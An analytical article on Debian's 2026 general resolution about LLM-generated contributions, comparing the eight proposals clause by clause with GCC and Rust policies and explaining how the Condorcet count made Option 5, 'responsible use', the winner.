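Spreemann took inspiration from two projects that make compilers, which translate source code into runnable software. GCC's *AI Policy* lets contributors use AI for research, debugging and help with reviewing patches as long as they keep the output out of their contributions. GCC declines "legally significant" contributions, meaning those of roughly 15 lines or more, if they contain or derive from LLM output, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). The other policy applies to the main code repository of the Rust programming language. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an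 LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) explains that five Rust teams adopted it and that it is not an official stance on LLMs. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets people use LLMs to answer questions, analyse, check, suggest and review, but "not to create".

Both policies come with exceptions that Option 7 lacks. The table applies all four texts to cases that a packager might meet.

| Case | Option 1 | Option 7 | GCC | Rust |
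|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model explains an error and the packager writes the fix | Barred, if "assistance" includes advice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model writes a one-word correction | Barred | Barred | Maintainers may accept it, if marked | Allowed with disclosure |
| A model writes a new test | Barred | Barred | Maintainers may accept it, if marked | Only under the rules for experiments |
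| A model translates a contributor's own message | Unclear | Barred, on a literal reading | Allowed if the contributor checks it | Allowed with disclosure, but discouraged |

The one-word correction matters more in Debian than in a compiler project, because so much packaging work consists of tiny changes. When Vila repaired hello's tests in April 2025, the problem was a tool missing from a list, and there is hardly more than one way to add it. Under Option 7, a packager could have asked a model what was missing and typed the name, but could not have let the model insert it, even though the resulting file would have been identical. The Rust policy avoids this by exempting trivial changes, which it defines as those that can be written in only one way, or almost only one way.

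Translation is a more serious gap. Spreemann defines generative AI by its output, the kind of thing people ordinarily produce for other people, which includes translated emails. Under this definition, someone with weak English could have used a model to read Debian's mailing lists but not to write to them. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a discussion on a Rust forum, a participant raised a similar problem with speech-to-text software that uses an LLM to correct transcription errors.

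The hardest case is a packager who reads a model's solution and then writes it out again. Option 7 has no rule about rewriting or editing, and *Programming and GR 2026 002* concludes that it apparently permits this. The Rust Project also permits it if the person learns from the model's suggestions and writes something from scratch, but it still counts a model's text as LLM-created no matter how much a person edits it. GCC's rule against longer contributions "derived from" LLM output may be stricter.

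Spreemann's argument suggests why rewriting might be acceptable. A packager who understands a fix well enough to write it independently has done the checking that someone else would otherwise have to do. But Option 7 would still have barred a contribution from a packager who checked the model's version just as carefully and submitted it unchanged.

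## The proposals to discourage LLM use without banning it

Three proposals encourage people to write patches themselves without forbidding LLM use: Ian Jackson's Option 3, "Reject LLMs as far as practical"; Tobias Frost's Option 6, "A cautious approach to generative AI"; and Holger Levsen's Option 8, whose title calls climate destruction a deal-breaker. Under Options 6 and 8, a packager could have submitted a model's patch unchanged without breaking any rule. Option 3 would also have allowed this, but the packager would have had to disclose the use of an LLM, and the package's maintainer could have refused the patch for that reason alone.

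### What Option 3 requests and what it requires

Jackson begins with a list of harms that repeats some from the angry message of January and adds others, including dangers to users' mental health and damage to the ways free software communities form. Vernon had described an example of that damage in February. People used to visit a project's website to learn something, and some stayed and joined in. If a model answers their questions instead, the project loses its supply of newcomers.

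Jackson concludes that using LLMs ethically and safely is "almost impossible". Jackson would prefer that no software Debian relies on contain LLM output, and that LLM text never replace human prose. But many upstream projects disagree, so Jackson considers a complete ban on LLM output in Debian "currently impractical".

The rest of the text on Debian's vote page consists of three requests and five requirements. Jackson requests that contributors avoid LLMs in their Debian work, that decision-makers within Debian discourage LLMs as much as is practical, and that everyone else refrain from using them too. He warns decision-makers that this will involve "uncomfortable compromises". Option 3 is the only proposal with a request to people outside the project. Vernon had asked for something similar in February, but seconded Option 8, which has no such request.

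The five requirements would have supplemented Debian's codes of conduct:

- People must write their messages to other people without any help from an LLM. Jackson's examples are bug reports, mailing list messages, discussions on Salsa and posts on Planet Debian, a site that collects contributors' blogs.
- Moderators and disciplinary teams may make narrow exceptions to the rule about messages, and they decide how to interpret it.
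- Contributors must disclose any use of LLMs for Debian work.
- Individual maintainers and projects may ban LLM contributions completely, and everyone else must respect those bans, including bans by upstream projects.
- Breaking these rules counts as a conduct violation and should lead to "swift and proportionate disciplinary action".

So a packager could have let an agent repair a build file, but would have had to write the reply to the bug report personally. Jackson gives no separate argument for treating messages more strictly than code, though the background section suggests one in its complaint that LLMs are filling the world with "bullshit". The reason for tolerating LLM code also doesn't apply to messages, because Debian depends on upstream projects for most of its code, while its own contributors and users write its bug reports and emails.

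Nussbaum's February draft had only asked people to label AI-generated messages. Labels work fairly well on a mailing list, where nobody has to read everything. They are less useful to a maintainer who receives a long LLM-written bug report, because someone still has to check whether the bug is real.

It is unclear which messages the rule covers. Jackson's examples don't include changelog entries or commit messages, which packagers write for other people to read and agents often draft. A contributor with weak English who has a model translate an email would apparently break the rule, as under Option 7, but Option 3, unlike Option 7, lets moderators make an exception.

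Dependence on upstream code explains why Jackson did not propose to keep LLM output out of Debian altogether, but not why Option 3 permits LLM-written packaging. Options 1 and 7 ban such packaging while exempting upstream code. Jackson also seconded Option 1, and so at least thought such a ban deserved a place on the ballot. Wouter Verhelst, the Debian voter who wrote *Programming and GR 2026 002*, thought Option 3 was more likely than Option 1 to reach the majority it needed, because it would not change the Social Contract.

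### Where Option 3 is stricter than a ban

Option 3, with its qualifier "as far as practical", would have been less strict than Option 1 about code but stricter about penalties. If a packager had let a model add a missing tool to a list, as in the repair of hello's tests, and told nobody, this would have broken the Social Contract under Option 1, but Geiger set no penalty. Option 3 would have allowed the packager to use the model, but concealing it would have been a conduct violation with disciplinary consequences.

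The disclosure rule also has no lower limit. Options 2 and 4 make some allowance for minor uses, while Jackson's wording covers "any use of LLMs for Debian work". Read literally, that includes asking a model what an error message means.

Analyses of the ballot classified Option 3 differently. The AI-assisted comparison on Debian's website labels it "Discourage", as it does Option 8. Hertzog put it with Options 1 and 7 among the choices that "forbid LLM usage in various ways". Verhelst called it weaker than Option 1 in some places and stronger in others, and did not find its conduct rules particularly well phrased. Verhelst's description is the most accurate, because Option 3 would have let people use a model to write code, with disclosure, wherever the maintainer allowed it, but not to write better English.

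### Option 6: avoidance as advice

Frost lists concerns about copyright, privacy, quality, the health of free software communities and the long-term effects of relying on AI-generated content. The list does not include energy use or scraping. Frost concludes from these concerns that contributors should avoid generative AI "where practical" and prefer human authorship and understanding. Frost explains that this is only advice because Debian has long relied on its contributors' judgement and has not prescribed how they work.

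Most of the remaining text is about how people who disagree can work together. Nobody has to use generative AI, and maintainers may decline contributions made with it. Frost encourages disclosure as "a courtesy to fellow contributors", so that people who prefer not to deal with AI-assisted content can make an informed choice. Disclosure does not mean that reviewers should hold the work to a different standard.

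### Option 8: climate as the deciding reason

In February, Holger Levsen (2026) emphatically supported Lieberman-Berg's plea not to hold a vote. In a June 2025 exchange about a project-wide LLM budget, Levsen had already opposed the companies, wanting to turn down an offer on moral grounds because "they stole and steal from everyone".

Option 8 has a different main argument. Levsen objects to the way companies train and promote the technology, and above all to the resources this consumes, but not to the technology as such, which is "just maths and enough training material". Levsen does not understand how someone could agree that worldwide LLM use is speeding up the destruction of the planet and not treat this as decisive.

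Levsen expects the reply that other activities do more damage, and answers that if others are not stopping, Debian has all the more reason to make up for them. Levsen also argues that a software project should care about the climate because protecting the planet its users live on is part of looking after them. This resembles the promise in Debian's Social Contract to put users and free software first, though Levsen does not cite it here.

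Despite citing a deal-breaker, Levsen only encourages contributors to avoid LLMs "where practical", as Frost does. Levsen says that Debian often cannot detect LLM use and cannot impose a policy on the projects it packages, and therefore calls the text "just a position statement".

Option 8 also gives opponents of LLMs less practical support than Option 6. It has no clause about a maintainer's freedom to refuse LLM work and no advice about keeping confidential material away from AI services. A maintainer could have cited Option 8's reasoning when turning down an LLM-written patch, but the option itself would not have given them the authority to refuse it.

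### Why an opponent of LLMs might not want a ban

Upstream code is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a consistent position on LLMs. During the February debate, a participant mentioned elementary OS, a Linux system that does not accept AI-generated code. The kernel developer Theodore Ts'o replied that elementary OS is based on Ubuntu and therefore uses the Linux kernel, whose maintainers were using neural networks to pick out fixes for older versions even before LLMs. The phrase "as far as practical" avoids drawing a line between Debian's own work and upstream code. A team choosing between two similar upstream programs could apply it by preferring the one with less LLM code, which neither ban would have required.

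The reason Levsen gives most directly for not banning LLMs is that their use is hard to detect. As Pogorelec notes, a maintainer reading a proposed change cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Whitton had made the same point to Nussbaum about refactoring, where a project could not discover an LLM's help even if it objected to it. A ban would therefore mainly restrain people honest enough to obey it. This is a good reason to prefer Option 6 or 8 to a ban, but it also counts against Option 3, because a moderator cannot easily prove that someone concealed their use of an LLM or had one polish an email.

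Some opponents also wanted to keep working with colleagues who use the tools. Levsen condemns the use of LLMs "but not LLM users". Whitton had objected in January to Jackson's anger at Nussbaum, but still seconded Option 3. That option's disciplinary clause is harder to reconcile with Levsen's distinction, because it would have penalized LLM users.

Andrea Pappacoda argued in February that critics mostly object to what creating LLMs does to free software, society and the environment, not to people getting help from a tool. Pappacoda would still have been uncomfortable with a ban because of one of their own projects, and later seconded Option 3 but neither of the proposed bans.

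### Verhelst on present harms and future models

Verhelst's August 2026 commentary begins with the history of programming languages. The earliest programmers entered numbers. Assembly languages replaced the numbers with readable instructions, languages such as COBOL and Fortran hid more of the machine, and SQL let people describe the data they wanted without explaining how to find it. Some people predicted that COBOL, and later SQL, would make specialists unnecessary. They were wrong both times, because working out exactly what to ask for still took skill. Verhelst suggests that LLMs might count as the next generation of programming languages, and expects current predictions about the end of programming to fail for the same reason. After some experiments, Verhelst concluded that an LLM can make a programmer more productive in certain niches.

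Verhelst still does not favour using LLMs now, and calls the present situation "disastrous", citing the load that data collection puts on websites, the disregard for software licences, and the energy and cooling that data centres need. But Verhelst regards these as faults in how companies currently build and run LLMs, which could in principle be avoided. Verhelst therefore argues that any statement by Debian should discourage LLM use today but allow that LLMs may not always be so harmful.

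Option 8 came closest to Verhelst's view, because Levsen condemns the environmental and moral harms of LLMs but not the technology itself. However, Levsen describes the text as Debian's "current position" without setting a condition for changing it, such as a model trained with renewable energy on work whose owners had agreed. Option 3 is further from Verhelst's view. Jackson uses the word "currently" to describe a ban as impractical, which suggests that stricter rules could follow, whereas Verhelst hoped for circumstances that would justify looser ones.

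Hertzog, who also saw potential in "LLM done right", wanted Debian to discourage the use of models from companies that behave unethically, though he was not sure there were any good ones. None of the three proposals makes this distinction, so a contributor running a small, openly developed model at home would have received the same advice as one paying for a commercial service. This is a weakness for Verhelst's purposes, since Debian would not encourage contributors who wanted to support a less harmful model.

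### Whether disapproval without rules changes anything

As voting closed, the forum commenter eleijeep complained that most of the ballot was "worded very sneakily" to win over opponents of AI while restricting almost nothing. The commenter thought Option 6 contained "nothing of substance" and described Option 8 as a position statement preceded by hand-wringing about the climate.

The commenter was right about what Options 6 and 8 permit. A packager who ignored the advice in these options would have faced no consequences, and the phrase "where practical" makes the advice easy to ignore, because people use LLMs when they find them practical. The suspicion of trickery is less convincing, because Levsen states openly that the text is not binding, and its supporters included Geiger, who had proposed the ban.

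The case for such statements is that people in a volunteer project care what their colleagues think of them. A newcomer learning packaging might do more of it by hand if Debian recommended that. A maintainer who declined an LLM-written patch could cite the project's stated view and not seem merely stubborn. Vernon made the related argument in February that AI companies benefit when people believe everyone will soon have to use their products, and that an organisation that publicly disagrees makes that belief harder to sustain. Geiger's ban would also have relied on this kind of influence.

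Still, some contributors who would obey a ban out of loyalty to the project would probably weigh a recommendation against other concerns, especially when short of time. The proposals include no evidence of how many people would change their habits under a ban or a recommendation.

Disapproval can also lead people to hide their LLM use. If Nussbaum was right in February about silent users, their colleagues' hostility had made them conceal their use more than reduce it. This is awkward for all three proposals, which disapprove of LLMs but also want people to disclose using them. Frost tries to make disclosure safe by promising that it will not affect the standards for review. Levsen promises not to condemn the person who used an LLM. Jackson makes disclosure compulsory, which gives contributors who have already hidden their LLM use a strong reason to keep hiding it.

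Hertzog doubted that any statement by Debian would influence policy-makers, and did not see how mentioning climate change in one would help. He still preferred Options 6 and 8 to the winning Option 5, which he thought left things roughly as they were and failed to acknowledge the concerns about AI.

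## The proposals to allow LLM use, and the policy that won

Lucas Nussbaum's Option 2, Pierre-Elliott Bécue's Option 4 and Marc Haber's Option 5 all allowed contributors to submit LLM-written work without advising them against it. Option 5 won. All three hold contributors responsible for what they submit, whatever tool produced it. Options 2 and 4 attach more rules to this responsibility than Option 5 does. They also mention ethical objections to the tools, which Option 5 leaves out.

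The idea of personal responsibility had already come up in 2024. According to *debian project 202504 summary*, a digest of that year's discussion, Mo Zhou proposed the rule "Let the person who use AI be responsible for AI's fault." Russ Allbery applied the same idea to Debian's policy manual. Anyone who had an AI tool summarise the manual would be responsible for any "nonsense or lies" in the summary, and the manual's editors would not spend time correcting them. Stefano Zacchiroli suggested a rule modelled on those of scientific journals, under which people could use AI to improve content but not to create it, and would have to disclose its use. None of the three permissive proposals in the 2026 vote distinguishes between improving and creating content, although Zacchiroli seconded Option 2.

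### Option 2: permission with six conditions

Nussbaum's proposal on Debian's vote page begins with the objections to LLMs: doubts about quality and legal status, the effects of AI on society, free software and the environment, and the behaviour of scrapers. Nussbaum then notes that many contributors nonetheless find the tools helpful. The proposal would have allowed contributions generated "partially or fully" by an LLM.

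In February Nussbaum had preferred the word "AI" to "LLM" because it also covers the company that runs the model and the agent on the contributor's machine. Under one of the six conditions, contributors should make sure that the company's terms do not restrict what Debian can do with the output. For example, if a provider forbade its customers to use the output in a competing product, a contributor could not properly offer that output to Debian, whose guidelines rule out limits on how people use a program.

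Contributors must also verify that they have the right to submit any third-party work in the output, and this condition is harder to meet. A model can reproduce code from a project with a restrictive licence, and Pogorelec points out that the output doesn't show where the code came from.

The condition on accountability is the broadest. Contributors vouch for the technical merit, security, licensing and usefulness of their work, and should understand it fully and be prepared to justify it. If a tool generated or substantially assisted with a significant portion of the work, they should disclose this where the intended readers will see it, in emails and bug discussions as well as in code. Nussbaum doesn't prescribe a form for the disclosure but suggests a trailer such as "Assisted-By:", which is a labelled line at the end of the message that accompanies a change.

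Contributors should also discuss bulk or autonomously generated contributions before submitting them. Nussbaum compares this to Debian's existing procedure for mass bug filing, in which someone reports the same problem in many packages. A person should oversee any automated process and remain accountable for what it does.

Finally, contributors must not give private or sensitive project information to tools that send it to "untrusted providers". Nussbaum does not define "untrusted", so two packagers could have disagreed about whether a large AI company counts. This is the only condition that uses the word "must". The others mostly use "should", but permission depends on meeting the conditions, so it is unclear whether someone who ignored a "should" would still have had permission. The AI-assisted comparison on Debian's website lists disclosure as required under Option 2.

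In *Optimistic take on AI*, a review of the ballot, Mahinovs (2026) called Option 2 an acceptable starting position. Mahinovs, who took part in the February debate, liked the disclosure condition because reviewers would know to look for different kinds of mistakes, but wanted the proposal to cover the choice of tool in more detail. Mahinovs thought it could have encouraged contributors to run models on their own machines or use environmentally responsible services, and stated a preference for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

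### Option 4: acceptance without approval

Under Bécue's proposal, Debian would not have endorsed or recommended AI assistants, because of concerns about ethics, legality and copyright. But Bécue considers them "already in use and here to stay", and calls a ban counter-productive and unenforceable. The text does not develop either point. A ban could be counter-productive if it drove away contributors, as Hertzog worried it would.

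Mahinovs found it odd to decline to recommend AI-assisted development and then immediately accept contributions made that way. The two positions are reasonably compatible if Debian cannot prevent the practice, because a project can set terms for something it doesn't recommend. Taking both positions would also have reflected a divided membership more honestly than an endorsement.

The rules cover only work done specifically for Debian. That work must comply with the DFSG, and submitters must have evaluated and understood it well enough to explain and defend it. They should mark AI-assisted work in a suitable place, such as the changelog. Bécue trusts submitters to judge whether using light tools like tab-completion needs to be marked, and they should mark it when in doubt.

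Bécue's proposal also has a rule for agents that the other proposals lack. Submitters must sign their contributions themselves and explicitly submit anything that would go into production, such as a package upload or a change to a repository's main branch. Without this rule, an agent with access to a packager's cryptographic key could prepare, sign and upload a package overnight. Options 2 and 5 require human responsibility for such work but have no rule about who signs it.

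Option 4 is stricter than Option 2 on confidential material. It rules out any cloud-based AI for personal data, information under embargo or discussions on Debian's private mailing list, even if the contributor trusts the provider. Contributors could still have used a model running on their own hardware.

Option 4 has no rule about bulk changes. Mahinovs thought this fair, because people already have to discuss bulk changes beforehand and AI is only another way to make them. Verhelst, in *Programming and GR 2026 002*, likewise thought Option 4 implied the requirements it left out, and did not see why the two proposals had not merged. Their practical rules are similar, but merging them would have meant deciding whether Debian should explicitly decline to recommend the tools, and whether to keep a clause, found in Nussbaum's proposal but not Bécue's, that lets the position change without another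 general resolution.

### Option 5, clause by clause

In February, Haber had agreed with a participant in the debate who wrote that the danger was low-quality AI output, not the tool, and that Debian should judge contributions by quality and correctness. Haber added that copyright remained a problem. Haber also thought it would be interesting to have the LLM's raw output as a separate commit, a recorded step in a project's history, to see how much of the final product was human work. Option 5 keeps the principle of judging contributions by quality and correctness, but it leaves the copyright problem open and does not ask for the separate commit.

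Joey Hess, who posts on social media as see shy jo (2026), said an LLM generated much of the winning text and linked to a July message on Debian's voting list. Hess joined Debian thirty years ago and left twelve years ago (*Debian and the sirens*, 2026). If Hess is right, the policy allows the way its author drafted it. A person probably typed the sentence on disclosure, because it misspells two words, "enourage" and "assitance", in an otherwise clean text.

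Four parts of the policy are new for Debian as a whole: the neutral stance, the claim about productivity, the encouragement to disclose, and the explicit refusal to take a position on copyright. The rest mostly applies existing expectations to AI tools.

Debian had no project-wide position before the vote. The 2024 discussion ended with Vaz's conclusion that teams should handle AI content by their own criteria, so people who wanted to use an LLM already could. The new stance neither endorses nor prohibits LLM use, but it gives them something to cite if a colleague objects. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* (2026) took it as permission, while Verhelst thought Haber had essentially refused to decide whether Debian should accept LLMs. Linuxiac's reading is the better one in practice, because Debian contributors do not need approval for tools that are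 not banned.

Haber writes that responsible use of generative AI can "substantially improve" contributors' productivity, leaving volunteers more of their limited time for work that needs expertise, judgement and collaboration. The text gives no evidence for this. The claim is the policy's only general judgement on the value of AI, and because it is favourable, the policy's stance is not entirely neutral.

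All contributions have to meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance, regardless of the tools used to make them. This restates existing practice. A packager cannot excuse a broken build file by blaming the model, and a reviewer should not demand more of a correct file because a model wrote it.

The clause leaves open whether a maintainer may refuse a good patch solely because an LLM wrote it. Options 3 and 6 expressly allow such refusals. Under Debian's constitution, nobody has to do work for the project, so a maintainer can probably decline the patch anyway. But the submitter could reply that Debian applies no special rules to AI. Hertzog wanted a further statement after the vote to confirm that maintainers may refuse such patches.

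**Understanding, review and testing.** Contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output, and to modify it where appropriate, before putting it into Debian. Haber calls blind acceptance inconsistent with Debian's established practices. Most of this duty is old, since Debian already told maintainers to check and test their packages before uploading them. Pogorelec describes the clause as "a polite way of saying don't ship what you haven't read" and notes that Debian did not add a new check for compliance. A Developer working alone can still upload a routine update that nobody else has looked at.

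**Disclosure.** Debian encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance but does not require it. Options 2 and 4 both use "should" for disclosure, with some allowance for minor uses of AI. Haber does not distinguish between a line completed by AI and a fully generated package, or suggest where to put the disclosure.

**Copyright.** Haber acknowledges that the legal status of AI output is unsettled in many countries. Debian takes no position on whether such output can be copyrighted or whether it derives from copyrighted works. Its existing licensing policies still apply. Contributors have to judge the legal status of material for themselves and should avoid any whose status they cannot "reasonably justify".

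**Confidential information.** Contributors should keep private communications, credentials, cryptographic keys and other non-public material out of third-party AI services unless someone has explicitly authorised the disclosure. The same applies to embargoed security bugs, which a small group keeps secret while it prepares a fix. Contributors already had a duty to protect such material, but applying it explicitly to AI services is new. Haber does not specify who can authorise disclosure. The policy's wording is "should ensure", which is weaker than Nussbaum's, although Linuxiac summarised the clause as something contributors "must not" do.

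Haber places this clause under the design of "workflows", which is sensible because an agent may read a password file that the packager never meant to show it. Pogorelec cites the security company GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025. The count gives a sense of how carelessly programmers handle secrets in general, but it does not measure how often people reveal them to AI services. The clause does not cover a model that runs entirely on the packager's machine, since no third party receives the data.

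**Bulk and automated changes.** Haber asks anyone planning mass bug reports, mass patches or other changes with a broad impact to seek "prior discussion and consensus". This mostly restates existing practice, which matters more when an agent can write hundreds of patches in a night. Nussbaum asks only for discussion, not consensus, but asks for it before any autonomously generated contribution, even a small one. Both proposals use the same sentence to ask for a human overseer.

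Haber concludes that generative AI is "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules" beyond Debian's existing standards. That is nearly true of the policy itself. The clearest exception is that the policy encourages people to disclose their use of AI, while Debian does not encourage them to disclose which text editor they use.

### Why supporters preferred it

Mahinovs gives the fullest argument for Option 5, which is that AI-assisted contributions already work well in Debian if people consistently apply the rules that cover everything else. Contributors already have to submit lawful work, take responsibility for it, protect private information and discuss mass changes. Mahinovs therefore sees nothing left for a separate AI policy to regulate, and calls Haber's text "a very well-worded position statement" for explaining this.

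The principle is easiest to defend for small changes, such as adding a missing dependency, where the resulting file is the same whether a packager or a model makes the change. Debian would gain nothing from treating the model's change differently, and could not easily tell the two apart.

The argument is less convincing for a long patch. Reviewers do not check every line with equal care, and knowing how someone produced a patch can help them decide where to look. Mahinovs accepts this when praising the disclosure condition in Option 2. A supporter of Option 5 can answer that contributors may still disclose their use of an LLM, and that the finished patch must meet the same standard. But a reviewer who does not know that an LLM was used will not know to look for its typical mistakes.

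Judging only the work also excludes some objections. A patch does not show how much electricity went into it, whether a company scraped Salsa to train the model, or what a newcomer failed to learn by not writing it. People who care most about these things reject the principle itself. Mahinovs replies to the objection about electricity that Debian has never required contributors to use sustainable power for work done without AI, so it should not make a special rule for AI. Mahinovs would support a sustainability policy for data centres if it applied regardless of AI. The comparison is fair for individual contributors, but it does not answer Geiger's complaint about the companies, whose scrapers had harmed Debian directly.

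Supporters also valued a position that Debian can revise. Mahinovs believes AI coding tools have developed so quickly that the quality problems Geiger listed have not existed in practice for at least a year. A detailed rule based on the models of 2024 could have been out of date by the time members voted. Verhelst, who took a much darker view of the AI industry, also credited Haber with recognising that the situation might change. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes a message in which Haber said after the vote that it was "just too early to take a final decision". Haber suggested returning to the question in about two years.

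Option 5 shares this advantage with Option 2, whose opening paragraph is the same. The paragraph still allows a general resolution when members need a decision and cannot agree, but it does not explain how anyone would otherwise recognise that the position had evolved. Small matters, such as a standard form for disclosure, could probably change by ordinary agreement. A change on the main question would almost certainly need another vote, because members who could not agree in 2026 are unlikely to reach consensus without one.

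### The concerns it leaves out

After the vote, a participant on Debian's mailing list, whom Slashdot quotes without naming, regretted that the winning text did not acknowledge "all the legitimate concerns around AI". The participant listed environmental impact, uncertainty about copyright and licensing, the health of free software communities, and the strain that scrapers put on the open web. The participant also thought Debian would have to work hard to keep a place for the "very large minority" of members who had wanted a ban or a statement against AI use.

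The complaint is only partly right about copyright, because Haber spends a whole paragraph on the legal uncertainty. But Haber treats it as an open question for lawyers, not as a reason to be uneasy about the tools. The text does not mention the other three concerns. Its favourable sentence about productivity makes the omission more noticeable, since a statement that left out both benefits and harms would have been easier to defend as neutral.

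Hertzog, who wanted Debian to accept LLM contributions, had made a similar objection two days before voting closed. He had decided that a clear answer on whether to accept them mattered more than a political statement about the AI industry. He thought Options 2 and 4 gave that answer while still acknowledging the problems with how companies build AI.

Acknowledging the concerns would have changed daily work little, since a packager could have used the same model for the same patch under any of the three texts. Option 2 lists the concerns at length, but Mahinovs complained that it does little beyond labelling them as concerns. Option 4 covers ethics, legality and copyright in half a sentence and does not mention the environment.

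The acknowledgement would have mattered more to the members on the losing side. Under Option 2, they would have lost the vote on the rules but could have pointed to a statement by Debian recognising their reasons. Option 5 has no such statement. Mahinovs would answer that guidance on the environment does not belong in a text about contributions. Leaving such guidance out is a reasonable way to keep a policy short, but Haber's text is the longest of the three.

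### One patch under all eight options

Suppose a Debian Developer wants to fix a build failure in a package that someone else maintains. The Developer asks a model on a company's servers to write the patch, then reads and tests it. The model also writes the message explaining the patch, and the Developer sends both to Debian's bug tracker. Everything the model received was already public.

| Option | The patch | The message | What the Developer has to do |
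|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban in the Social Contract | Forbidden | Unclear; the list of examples covers only official communication | Write the patch without an LLM |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Allowed | Allowed | Should disclose the LLM's part in both, and check the service's terms and the right to submit any third-party code |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Allowed, unless the maintainer bans LLM work; Debian asks people to avoid it | Forbidden, unless moderators make an exception | Must disclose any LLM use and write the message personally |
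| 4. Accept for Debian work | Allowed | Allowed | Should mark LLM use; must understand the work and add any signatures personally |
| 5. Responsible use (adopted) | Allowed | Allowed | Should understand, review and test the work; Debian encourages disclosure |
| 6. Cautious approach | Allowed but discouraged; the maintainer may decline it | Allowed but discouraged | Remains responsible; Debian encourages disclosure |
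| 7. Created by humans | Forbidden | Forbidden | May ask the model for advice, but must write both personally |
| 8. Avoid on climate grounds | Allowed but discouraged | Allowed but discouraged | Remains responsible; Debian appreciates disclosure |

If the patch fixed an embargoed security bug, Option 4 would forbid sending the details to a hosted model, and Option 2 would forbid this if the provider was untrusted. Under Option 5 the Developer should first get explicit authorisation, and under Option 6 the Developer should take particular care not to disclose the details. The other four proposals have no rule about confidential material, so the Developer would have to rely on Debian's ordinary expectations about keeping security bugs secret.

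## How the votes were counted and what they show

Voting closed at the end of 28 August 2026, after 425 Debian Developers had ranked the eight proposals and "None of the above". Debian's counting program started about three minutes later. Pogorelec reports that Project Secretary Kurt Roeckx then announced that Option 5 had won.

Option 5 won because, for each of the other options, more voters ranked Option 5 above it than below it. Option 5 may still have been the first choice of only a few voters.

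### What one ballot contributes

Voters email the Secretary a signed form on which they number the options, with 1 as the best. They may give several options the same number, and any they leave blank are tied for last place. The vote-counting program compares the options two at a time, tallying how many voters ranked each above the other, rather than awarding points for high rankings. Voters who ranked the two equally don't count in that comparison.

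One voter, Raphaël Hertzog, published his ranking two days before voting closed. He put Options 2 and 4 first, then Options 6 and 8, then Option 5, then "None of the above". He put Options 7, 1 and 3 last because he did not want Debian to forbid LLM use. He listed the options in groups, and it is unclear whether he ranked the options within each group equally.

If Hertzog voted as he wrote, he was one of the 148 people who preferred Option 2 to Option 5 and one of the 281 who preferred Option 5 to "None of the above". His ballot would have counted against Option 5, the winner, in its comparisons with the four proposals he ranked higher, and for it in the other four.

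Wouter Verhelst's *Programming and GR 2026 002* calls the nine-entry ballot "convoluted and complicated" and describes reading every text before ranking them. Many voters ranked some options equally. Options 2 and 4, which Verhelst thought could have been a single proposal, were tied on 108 of the 425 ballots.

### The tests against None of the above

Each proposal first has to meet a quorum. Debian's constitution sets this at three times half the square root of the number of Developers:

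$$3 \times \frac{\sqrt{1045}}{2} \approx 48.5$$

Each proposal had to meet the quorum separately, which meant that at least 49 people had to rank it above "None of the above", however many voted in total. All eight proposals easily met the quorum. The lowest count was 144, for Option 1.

A proposal must then beat "None of the above" by the required majority. Seven of the proposals needed more people to rank them above "None of the above" than below it. Option 1 would have changed the Social Contract, so it needed three people to rank it above for every one who ranked it below.

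The table gives the results from the full count published by Debian (2026). The last column shows how many voters preferred each option to Option 5, then how many preferred Option 5.

| Option | Above None of the above | Below None of the above | Ratio | Against Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Responsible use | 281 | 126 | 2.23 | |
| 2. Allow with conditions | 267 | 139 | 1.92 | 148 to 203 |
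| 6. Cautious approach | 276 | 133 | 2.08 | 130 to 210 |
| 4. Accept for Debian work | 259 | 146 | 1.77 | 115 to 232 |
| 8. Avoid on climate grounds | 225 | 176 | 1.28 | 154 to 244 |
| 7. Created by humans | 213 | 192 | 1.11 | 139 to 251 |
| None of the above | | | | 126 to 281 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | 176 | 230 | 0.77 | 127 to 272 |
| 1. Ban in the Social Contract | 144 | 257 | 0.56 | 115 to 287 |

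Option 1 failed, with 144 voters ranking it above "None of the above" and 257 ranking it below. It needed a three-to-one majority, or 301 of those 401 voters, but it would have failed under a simple majority too.

None of the other proposals in the August 2026 vote reached the three-to-one majority needed to change a founding document either. Option 5 came closest, at 2.23 to one. Of the 407 people who expressed a preference, 281 supported it, and writing it into the Social Contract would have required 306.

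Option 3 needed only a simple majority but failed by 176 to 230. Verhelst had expected it to have a better chance than Option 1, and it did come closer. Its failure is more surprising than Option 1's because Options 6 and 8, which also discouraged LLM use, won simple majorities. So did Option 7, which was stricter than Option 3 about code.

Only Options 1 and 3 would have changed Debian's standing rules. Option 1 would have changed the Social Contract, and Option 3 would have changed the codes of conduct and was the only proposal that threatened disciplinary action. Some voters who disapproved of LLMs may have been unwilling to support such measures, but the count does not show voters' reasons.

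### Comparing the survivors

Debian's program drops the options that fail and compares the rest in pairs. If one option beats every other in these comparisons, it wins. This is known as a Condorcet method.

Sometimes no option beats all the others, because majority preferences can form a circle. This happened among the losing options in 2021, when the Developers voted on Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation, which he had founded. According to Debian's page for that vote, a call to remove the whole board beat a proposal to discourage working with the foundation, by 139 to 131. That proposal beat a milder call for better governance, by 150 to 140, and the milder call beat the call to remove the board, by 156 to 146. The circle did not affect the outcome, because a proposal to make no public statement beat all three, though it beat the milder call by only one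 vote.

To deal with circles, Debian works out the Schwartz set. Option A "reaches" option B if A beats B directly or through a chain of defeats of any length. An option belongs to the Schwartz set if it reaches every option that reaches it. If three options form a circle and no other option beats any of them, all three belong because each reaches the other two. The program then discards the weakest defeats among the options in the set until it has a winner. The Project Leader has a casting vote for ties.

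None of this was necessary in 2026. No option beat Option 5, either directly or through a chain of defeats, and it was the only option in the Schwartz set. Dropping Options 1 and 3 beforehand did not help Option 5, which would have beaten both by more than two to one.

All nine entries fall into a single order in which each beats everything below it: Options 5, 2, 6, 4, 8 and 7, then "None of the above", then Options 3 and 1. The results contain no circles, so this order does not depend on how Debian breaks them.

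The method also kept the permissive side from splitting its vote. If each Developer could have chosen only one option, Options 2, 4 and 5 would have competed for many of the same voters, and a less popular proposal could have won. Because the count compared options in pairs, a voter who liked all three could rank them above the rest without the three taking support from each other.

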